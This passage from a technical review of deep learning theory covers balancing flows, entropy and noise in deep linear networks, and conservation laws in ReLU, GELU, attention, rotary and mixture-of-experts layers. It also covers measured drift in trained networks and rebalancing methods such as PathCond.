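Lindsey and Menon use these facts to split training into two processes. The balancing flow keeps W fixed and follows the steepest descent of half the total layer energy among the factorisations of W. The learning flow keeps the weights balanced and lowers the loss by changing W. For the balancing flow they prove that

D_l(t) = e^(-2t) D_l(0)

whenever W has full rank, regardless of depth, width or the starting weights.

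The rate is the same as for weight decay with g = 1, because only the part of weight decay that moves the weights among the factorisations of W changes the imbalances. Weight decay pulls the weights straight towards the origin, and the rest of this pull is perpendicular to the set of factorisations. That perpendicular part points along a possible training direction, and the imbalances do not change along such directions.

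For two weights, the balancing flow is

da/dt = -a(a² - b²)/(a² + b²),  db/dt = b(a² - b²)/(a² + b²).

Starting from (2, 1), the weights reach about (1.49, 1.34) at t = 1. The product stays at 2, while c falls from 3 to 0.41 and the total energy from 5 to 4.02.

In larger networks, each step of this flow requires solving a system of linear equations. Lindsey and Menon also give an alternative that descends the squared size of the imbalances:

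dW_l/dt = 2(W_l D_(l-1) - D_l W_l),  with D_0 = D_N = 0.

This flow is easy to compute and converges to a single balanced point from any starting point, but its imbalances no longer follow a simple formula.

In ordinary training with weight decay, balancing and learning happen at the same time. Lindsey and Menon suggest treating balancing as the fast process, because the imbalances decay exponentially at the rate 2g, and they leave a rigorous version for later work. But near the final weights of the two-weight network, ab converges at the rate 2(s - g) and the imbalance decays at the rate 2g. Balancing is therefore faster only if g exceeds s/2, when weight decay reduces ab to less than half of its target s. With s = 2 and g = 0.1, the rates are 3.8 and 0.2, so the network fits first and balances later. The learning flow on balanced weights then describes the end of training well, but not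 the period in which most of the loss disappears.

### Entropy as the volume behind a matrix

Weight decay picks out the balanced factorisations of W, and random noise can then move the weights among them. The set of balanced factorisations has a larger volume for some matrices than for others. *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network* defines the entropy S(W) as the logarithm of this volume. Including unbalanced factorisations would make the volume infinite, because the factors of a matrix can be arbitrarily large.

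In the two-weight network, only (√2, √2) and (-√2, -√2) are balanced and give ab = 2. The noise has nowhere to go, so the smallest useful example has two layers of 2-by-2 matrices. Let W = U Σ V^T have the singular values σ_1 and σ_2. Its balanced factorisations are

W_1 = Q √Σ V^T,  W_2 = U √Σ Q^T,

where Q is any rotation or reflection of the hidden layer. As Q turns, the eight weights trace out a circle around the origin. Its squared radius is the total layer energy, 2(σ_1 + σ_2). The reflections add a second circle of the same size. The volume is the combined length of the circles, and its logarithm is

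S(W) = constant + ½ log(σ_1 + σ_2).

For N square layers of any width and a W of full rank, the formula becomes

S(W) = constant + ½ × the sum over i < j of log[(σ_i² - σ_j²)/(σ_i^(2/N) - σ_j^(2/N))].

To derive this formula, the paper considers one pair of singular values at a time and measures how far a small rotation of each hidden layer moves the weights. Rotations of neighbouring hidden layers both move the weight matrix between them, so their effects overlap. The squared lengths of these movements and their overlaps form a matrix with λ_i² + λ_j² on the diagonal and -λ_i λ_j next to the diagonal, where λ_i = σ_i^(1/N). The determinant of this matrix is the fraction inside the logarithm, and the volume is proportional to the determinant's square root.

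The formula applies only when D_l = 0. One can define the same volume for other imbalances, but rotations alone then generally do not reach all the weights in the set, and nobody has computed the volume. Contreras, Nahas and Kotwal (2026) extended the formula to complex and quaternionic weights in *On the Entropy Formula for Real, Complex, and Quaternionic Deep Linear Networks*. With complex weights, even the two-weight network has a circle of balanced settings, because one weight can gain a phase that the other cancels.

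### How noise pushes the end-to-end matrix

Menon places the weights "upstairs" and the end-to-end matrices "downstairs". Above each matrix W is the set of balanced weights whose product is W. In his basic model, noise moves the weights only within the set above the current W, while the gradient of the loss moves them from one set to another.

Such noise affects W even though every point in the set gives the same matrix. Menon explains why with a point on a sphere that takes small random steps at right angles to the radius. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step ends slightly outside the sphere. In d dimensions, the radius r of a point with standard random motion grows at the rate (d - 1)/(2r).

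The circles in the 2-by-2 example behave the same way. Random motion along a circle increases its radius, whose square is 2(σ_1 + σ_2). At temperature T and without any loss, σ_1 + σ_2 grows at exactly the rate T. The noise therefore pushes W towards matrices with more entropy.

The free energy combines this push with the loss:

F(W) = E(W) - T S(W),

where E is the loss as a function of W and T is the temperature, the 1/β of the opening section. When the noise acts only within the sets, W follows a smooth path of steepest descent on F, in the same geometry as the balanced flow. Menon's model also allows additional noise that makes W itself fluctuate.

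For two layers, whitened inputs and modes of strengths 2 and 1, the stationary point of F aligned with the data satisfies

σ_1 = 2 + T/(2(σ_1 + σ_2)),  σ_2 = 1 + T/(2(σ_1 + σ_2)).

Noise therefore raises both strengths by the same amount, whereas weight decay lowers both by g.

| Training | First mode | Second mode |
|---|---|---|
| No noise or weight decay | 2 | 1 |
| Weight decay, g = 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
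| Noise, T = 0.6 | 2.09 | 1.09 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

The two effects cancel exactly in the last row because T/(2 × 3) equals g.

### Equilibria with equal singular values

Chen and colleagues find the equilibria of F when E depends only on the singular values of W and treats them all alike. More precisely, E is an increasing function of a sum of convex functions, one for each singular value. They prove that at equilibrium all the singular values are equal. For E = ½ × the sum of the σ_i², with N layers of width d, the common value is

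σ = √(T(d - 1)(1 - 1/N)/2).

The singular vectors keep their starting directions, so W converges to σ times an orthogonal matrix that the start determines.

For two layers of width 2, the common value is √T/2. At T = 0.04, both singular values converge to 0.1, although they would go to zero under the loss alone. Near equilibrium, their average approaches 0.1 at a rate of 0.4, and the difference between them shrinks at a rate of 0.2. Chen and colleagues show that in larger networks, too, the differences decay more slowly than the common size converges.

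The nuclear norm is an exception in this smallest network because both it and the entropy depend only on σ_1 + σ_2. F therefore determines this sum but not the difference between the two singular values. Weight decay acts on W as a nuclear norm penalty here, so noise and weight decay without data would not make the singular values equal.

Equal singular values are surprising from the viewpoint of random matrix theory, where noise usually drives eigenvalues apart. The symmetric 2-by-2 matrices with eigenvalues x_1 and x_2 form a circle whose length is proportional to |x_1 - x_2|. As the eigenvalues meet, the circle shrinks to a point, because rotating a multiple of the identity leaves it unchanged. The entropy falls to minus infinity, which repels the eigenvalues from each other.

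In a deep linear network, the rotations act on the hidden layer. Rotating the hidden neurons changes W_1 and W_2 even if σ_1 = σ_2, so the circle keeps its radius of √(2(σ_1 + σ_2)). In the entropy formula, the numerator σ_1² - σ_2² and the denominator both vanish when the singular values are equal, but their ratio stays positive. With two layers of width 2, the entropy rises equally fast in both singular values. With more layers, it rises faster in the smaller one, which favours equality. This result corrects Menon's earlier description of the entropy term as an analogue of the electrical repulsion between charges.

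### Does small noise select a solution?

The assumption about E excludes most learning problems. The squared loss with whitened inputs satisfies it only if the target is the zero matrix, because otherwise rotating W changes the fit. Chen and colleagues present their result as a solvable benchmark and leave matrix completion as an open problem.

*An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network* conjectures that entropy also explains why training finds a particular solution when many fit the data. As T goes to zero, the minimisers of F would approach the solutions that gradient descent reaches in problems such as matrix completion.

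This cannot hold for every such problem as stated. The earlier matrix [[m, 1], [1, 0]], in which only m is unknown, is a counterexample. Its singular values add up to √(m² + 4), so with two layers the entropy grows without limit as |m| increases, while the loss stays at zero. F then has no minimum at any positive temperature. Adding weight decay restores a minimum, which among the perfect fits lies at m = 0 whenever T is at most 4g. But this solution results from the penalty, since it has the smallest nuclear norm, and its two singular values are equal, so the entropy has not produced a low-rank matrix.

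### Designed noise and mini-batch noise

Menon writes that his noise corresponds loosely to rounding errors and does not model mini-batches, discrete steps or random initialisation. The noise in his basic model moves the weights only in directions that keep W fixed, whereas mini-batch gradients are perpendicular to those directions. His noise also continues when the network fits every example perfectly, but mini-batch noise stops there. The entropy formula therefore does not describe the drift that mini-batches cause.

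Lindsey and Menon also consider independent noise of equal strength on every weight, together with weight decay. If the noise is weak, and one looks only at weights that give a particular W, they spread evenly over the balanced factorisations of that W. Such noise does not keep the weights exactly balanced, however. Averaged over many runs, the imbalance obeys

d(mean D_l)/dt = -2g (mean D_l) + 2T(d_(l-1) - d_(l+1)) I,

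because a hidden neuron in layer l has d_(l-1) incoming weights and d_(l+1) outgoing ones, and noise adds energy to each of them at the same rate. If the two widths are equal, the average imbalance still decays as e^(-2gt), although single runs fluctuate around it. With 10 inputs and one output, each diagonal entry of D_1 settles at an average of 9T/g instead of zero.

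## Carrying the analysis over to nonlinear networks

The imbalances D_l stay constant because inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers of a linear network does not change the output. In a nonlinear network, an activation function separates the two matrices, so only matrices that can be moved from one side of it to the other can still give a conservation law of this kind.

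### ReLU keeps the diagonal

For every positive k, ReLU(kz) = k ReLU(z). Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights w_in by k and dividing its outgoing weights w_out by k therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. For k close to 1, this moves the weights along (w_in, -w_out), which is half the gradient of |w_in|² - |w_out|². The loss has no slope in that direction, so gradient flow keeps this difference constant. The same holds in a linear network, where the difference is a diagonal entry of D_l. Du and colleagues proved the law for networks of any depth, including those with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. The argument does not extend to the off-diagonal entries of D_l, which come from mixing two hidden neurons, because applying ReLU after mixing generally gives a different result from applying it before.

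A network with one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output shows the difference. Let the incoming weights be a = (√3, -1) and the outgoing weights b = (0, 1), and train on the single point x = 1, y = 2. The second neuron receives -1 and outputs zero, so its weights never change. The first receives a positive input and behaves like the two-weight linear network, so its incoming and outgoing weights move from (√3, 0) to (2, 1).

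| Quantity | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| a_1² - b_1² | 3 | 3 |
| a_2² - b_2² | 0 | 0 |
| a_1 a_2 - b_1 b_2 | -1.73 | -3 |

Without the activation function, all three quantities would stay constant and fix the curve along which the four weights move. With ReLU, the point x = 1 moves only the first neuron and x = -1 only the second, so the data also determine the direction in which the weights move. ReLU loosens the constraints more in larger networks. With 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, the linear network's conservation laws confine the 1,100 weights to a 55-dimensional surface. The ReLU network has only 100 laws, one per hidden neuron, which leave 1,000 dimensions.

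Two-layer ReLU networks have no other conservation laws, as long as no two hidden neurons switch on and off at the same boundary. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extends this complete list to convolutional layers, where each channel takes the place of a neuron.

Activations that raise their input to a power p have a similar law. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by k multiplies its output by k^p, so dividing its outgoing weights by k^p leaves the network's function unchanged. The corresponding conserved quantity is |w_in|² - p|w_out|², where w_in includes the bias. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that deep networks with these activations have no other conservation laws, provided that only finitely many weight settings compute the same function when settings that differ only by these rescalings or the order of the neurons are counted as one. They know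 of no earlier complete list for a deep architecture.

### Smooth activations and gates

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, often use smoother activations. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z, and SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(-z)). Doubling the input of either function does not generally double the output. For example, GELU(1) is 0.84, but GELU(2) is 1.95, not 1.68. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network with one hidden layer of GELU or SiLU neurons has no conservation laws apart from constants.

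The proof for functions like SiLU extends the inputs to complex numbers. A SiLU neuron's output then becomes infinite at certain inputs, called poles, which depend on the neuron's incoming weights. For almost all weights, different neurons have different poles, so their contributions to the conservation condition cannot cancel, and each must be zero.

The theorem excludes exact conservation laws, but a quantity conserved in the linear network may still change slowly. For a neuron with activation φ, the difference |w_in|² - |w_out|² changes at a rate proportional to zφ'(z) - φ(z), which is zero for ReLU. For GELU, this expression equals z² times the standard normal density at z, which never exceeds 0.3 and approaches zero as z nears 0 or grows large in magnitude. With a GELU neuron and a target of 2, the two-weight network starting at (√3, 0) ends near (2.03, 1.00), and a² - b² rises from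 3 to 3.13, a drift that smaller steps would not remove.

Many language models use SwiGLU layers, which compute A(SiLU(Bx) ⊙ Cx), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The nonlinearity acts only on Bx. Multiplying a row of C by a nonzero constant and dividing the matching column of A by it leaves the output unchanged, so for each hidden neuron, the squared norm of its column of A minus the squared norm of its row of C stays constant. Tran and colleagues show that these are the only conservation laws and that none of them involves B.

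### Attention

Attention layers let each token, such as a word or part of a word, draw information from the others. If the rows of X represent the tokens, one attention head computes

softmax(X Q K^T X^T) X V O^T,

where softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The query and key matrices Q and K affect the output only through the product Q K^T, and the value and output matrices V and O only through V O^T. Each pair is in effect a two-layer linear network inside a nonlinear one. Du and colleagues had already noted that the full matrix law needs only two consecutive layers with no activation between them, whatever the rest of the network does. Here it gives the invariants

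Q^T Q - K^T K  and  V^T V - O^T O.

Marcotte and colleagues proved that this list is complete for a single head if the matrices meet certain rank conditions. They also showed that every head of a multi-head layer conserves both matrices, but left open whether there are other conservation laws. Tran and colleagues offered a proof that there are none, but Nguyen and Montúfar point out that it does not show that every solution of the equations it derives is locally a function of the known invariants. They give their own proof, which also covers grouped-query attention, where several query matrices share one key and one value matrix. The invariants for each group are the sum of the Q^T Q minus K^T K, and V^T V minus the sum of the O^T O.

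There are far fewer of these laws than weights. In a model of width 768 with heads of width 64, each head has 196,608 weights and 4,160 independent laws, about 2 per cent as many.

### Rotary positions and expert routing

Attention needs a way to represent word order. Adding a fixed vector for each position to the input leaves the list of laws unchanged. Rotary position encoding, which is more common in recent language models, groups the columns of Q and K into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. A matrix inserted between Q and K^T must now commute with all these rotations, so within each pair it can only stretch both columns equally or rotate them. As in linear networks, the inserted rotations give no law. Tran and colleagues prove that the only conserved quantity left for each pair is the squared norm of its columns in Q minus that of its columns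 in K. For a head of width 64, the number of laws for Q and K falls from 2,080 to 32, while the laws for V and O are unaffected.

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several small networks, the experts, and a router that decides how much each contributes. Each SwiGLU expert has its own conservation laws. If the router computes softmax(Wx), adding the same vector to every row of W does not change the contributions, so the sum of the rows of W stays constant during training. According to Tran and colleagues, the layer has the same conservation laws when it uses only the k highest-scoring experts for each input, if k is at least two.

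They also state that the list is unchanged if the router uses sigmoids divided by their sum, but this is incorrect for the router law. With two experts, input 1 and router weights 1 and -1, the two weights move at rates proportional to 0.27 and -0.73, so their sum changes. When the router weights are near zero, the factors 0.27 and 0.73 are both replaced by values close to ½, so the sum is nearly constant.

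### From one block to a whole network

Modern networks stack many such blocks, usually with skip connections that add a block's input to its output. The added input does not depend on the block's weights, so it does not change the block's conservation laws. Marcotte and colleagues prove that in residual networks and simplified transformers, the laws involving only one block's weights are exactly those of the block in isolation.

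Skip connections remove conservation laws between blocks. In a plain ReLU network, the last layer of one block and the first layer of the next share an invariant, because one can scale up the first and scale down the second without changing the output. With a skip connection, the second layer also receives a signal that bypasses the first, so this rescaling changes the output. Marcotte and colleagues prove that, for convolution filters as large as the input, no conservation law depends only on such a pair of layers.

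A whole network can also have laws that none of its blocks has. Their example has one input and two residual blocks, with weights u and v in the first and s and t in the second. When u, v and t have the same sign there are three independent laws instead of two. If both blocks are balanced and positive (u = v and s = t), the extra one is

log u + u²/2 - log s - s²/2,

which links the two blocks. In a numerical search with two blocks and more than one input, Marcotte and colleagues found no extra laws.

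Showing that known conservation laws still hold is easier than showing that no others exist. Nguyen and Montúfar show that part of a network keeps its laws inside any larger network whose output depends on that part only through the function it computes. Their examples include low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a large model by training two thin matrices A and B and adding their product AB to a fixed weight matrix. The entries of A^T A - B B^T also stay constant in this case. Neither Marcotte and colleagues nor Tran and colleagues have a complete list of laws for transformers with normalisation layers.

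All of these results assume gradient flow, whereas practitioners usually train transformers with Adam. Marcotte and colleagues ran numerical tests with a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. They found no conservation laws for two-layer linear networks or attention layers, except when the linear network had one weight per layer.

### Measured drift

Four groups tracked these quantities while training real networks by gradient descent or its mini-batch version, SGD.

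| Study | Network and data | Training | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Three-layer ReLU network, 1,000 examples | 10,000 steps | Final layer energies of 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68, after nearly equal starts of 0.1 |
| Marcotte and colleagues | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10; transformer on IMDb film reviews | SGD; for ResNet-18, 50 steps of size 0.001 to 0.005 | Proportional to the squared step size |
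| Tran and colleagues | Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet; language models with four experts on Penn Treebank and WikiText-103 | 5 to 300 epochs, or 15,000 steps | Proportional to the number of steps and the squared step size |
| Nguyen and Montúfar | Six-layer character-level language model on Shakespeare | 20,000 steps of size 0.01 | Mostly smaller than in comparison quantities, with exceptions |

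Du and colleagues write that the differences between layer energies stayed below 0.14, but the final values they report differ by up to 0.86, which is still only 2 per cent of the energies. In a second run, the layers started with energies of about 10, 1 and 0.1 and ended at 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The difference between the first two grew only from about 9 to 9.85, while their ratio fell from 10 to 1.2. When the difference is conserved, layers therefore become more equal in relative terms as they grow.

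Small drift is weak evidence of conservation if the weights have hardly moved. Tran and colleagues therefore also tracked quantities that need not stay constant, such as Q^T Q + K^T K, and found that these changed much more. However, some of their runs were short in gradient-flow time. On WikiText-103, 15,000 steps of size at most 0.00001 add up to at most 0.15 units of time, compared with 200 for Nguyen and Montúfar's 20,000 steps.

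Their longer run gave a more mixed result. The model learned to produce recognisable words and dialogue, and the query-key invariants drifted much less than the corresponding sums. But in two of the six layers, the value-output invariants drifted less than the sums only during the first 5,000 steps. This drift accumulates, so a conservation law that describes early training well may not accurately describe the final weights.

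Neither Tran and colleagues nor Nguyen and Montúfar used weight decay in any of their runs. With weight decay, a rescaled version of each invariant stays constant under gradient flow, as in linear networks.

### When a ReLU network learns like a linear one

Two networks can conserve the same quantities and still learn differently. *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2024) gives conditions under which the whole linear solution carries over to a two-layer ReLU network without biases. For every input x, the data must contain -x equally often, and the target for -x must be the negative of the target for x. The weights must also start small, so that they become nearly rank one early in training.

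This is because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. Under these conditions, the absolute values cancel between neurons with positive and negative outgoing weights, leaving only the linear half. The ReLU network therefore learns the same function as a linear network, but half as fast and with weights √2 times as large. If the linear network reaches half its target at t = 1.32, the ReLU network does so at t = 2.64. In simulations, the rescaled weights of the two networks differed by less than 1 per cent.

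In the exact rank-one version of this result, every entry of D_1 stays at zero. ReLU does not generally conserve the off-diagonal entries, but the symmetry of the data keeps them at zero here. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (Galley et al., 2026) studies laws of this kind more generally and relates them to both the symmetry of the data and the architecture.

The equivalence holds for a restricted set of tasks, in which the nonlinearity does not help. A two-layer ReLU network without biases always computes the sum of a linear function and an even function (one that has the same value at x and -x). If the target changes sign when the input does, the network can do no better than a linear fit.

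Deeper ReLU networks can represent some nonlinear functions of this type, and in these networks the equivalence fails even for linear targets. When Zhang and colleagues trained such networks from small weights, the first and last layers became rank one, as in a linear network, but the middle layers became rank two with almost no negative entries.

The nonlinear experiments in earlier sections also gave mixed results. Small weights settled on a direction early in training with squared ReLU activations, and self-attention learned in steps. But tanh networks may not continue to later steps, and a much larger second layer can speed up feature learning in ReLU networks instead of making training lazy. Sharpness also no longer simply rises with the difference in layer energies.

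Predictions carry over to nonlinear networks best when the weights are small and the network's output is still close to a simple homogeneous function. Predictions about later training depend more on which neurons are active for which inputs, and the conserved quantities do not contain this information.

### Rebalancing the layers

Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the values of its invariants without changing the function, so practitioners can choose those values freely, before or during training. The choice can matter a great deal at a finite step size. Suppose the two-weight network has target 3 and currently outputs 2. From a = b = √2, a gradient step of size 0.1 changes the output to 2.42. From a = 20 and b = 0.1, which give the same initial output, a step of the same size changes it to about 42. A ReLU between the two weights makes no difference here, because the signal is positive.

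*Path-SGD* (2015) makes this observation for ReLU networks and seeks an update rule that treats equivalent networks alike. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) reports a large performance gap on MNIST between balanced and unbalanced starts. In both papers, "balanced" means that different neurons have incoming weights of similar size, which differs from its meaning for deep linear networks.

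Another approach is to keep ordinary gradient descent and rescale the weights. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that this helps. It describes a ReLU network by the products of the weights along each path from a neuron to an output. Rescaling leaves these products unchanged but alters the matrix that converts the gradient of the loss into their rate of change. The paper's algorithm, PathCond, picks the rescaling that brings this matrix closest to the identity, so that training resembles plain gradient descent on the products. Because ResNet-18 has about 10^53 paths, PathCond has to find the rescaling without forming the matrix.

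With PathCond applied once, at the start of training, the network reached the baseline's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 1.5 times fewer epochs. Lebeurrier and colleagues report that it never made training worse in their experiments. Rescaling did not change the starting function, so the gain came from starting at a different one of the equivalent weight settings. PathCond does not aim for equal incoming and outgoing norms, so this result does not show that they are best. On toy examples, several older criteria, such as the smallest total norm or the smallest gradient, select the same rescaling, but in larger networks they select different ones.

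Other methods do aim for particular norms. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* trains a network by adding neurons one at a time, and rescaling the existing weights can change which neuron it adds next. For one task, it rebalanced the weights after every round with Saul's 2023 algorithm. In the other experiments, the weights typically stayed nearly balanced without this step. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) instead penalizes the mismatch between each neuron's incoming and outgoing norms.

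*Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), which is intended for transformers, writes a weight matrix as U D V, where D is diagonal. It resets the columns of U and the rows of V to a fixed length and moves the remaining scale into D, so the product stays the same. Because the reset does not change the loss, the standard argument that gradient descent lowers the loss still applies. This shows that the method is safe in an idealised setting, but not that it speeds up training.
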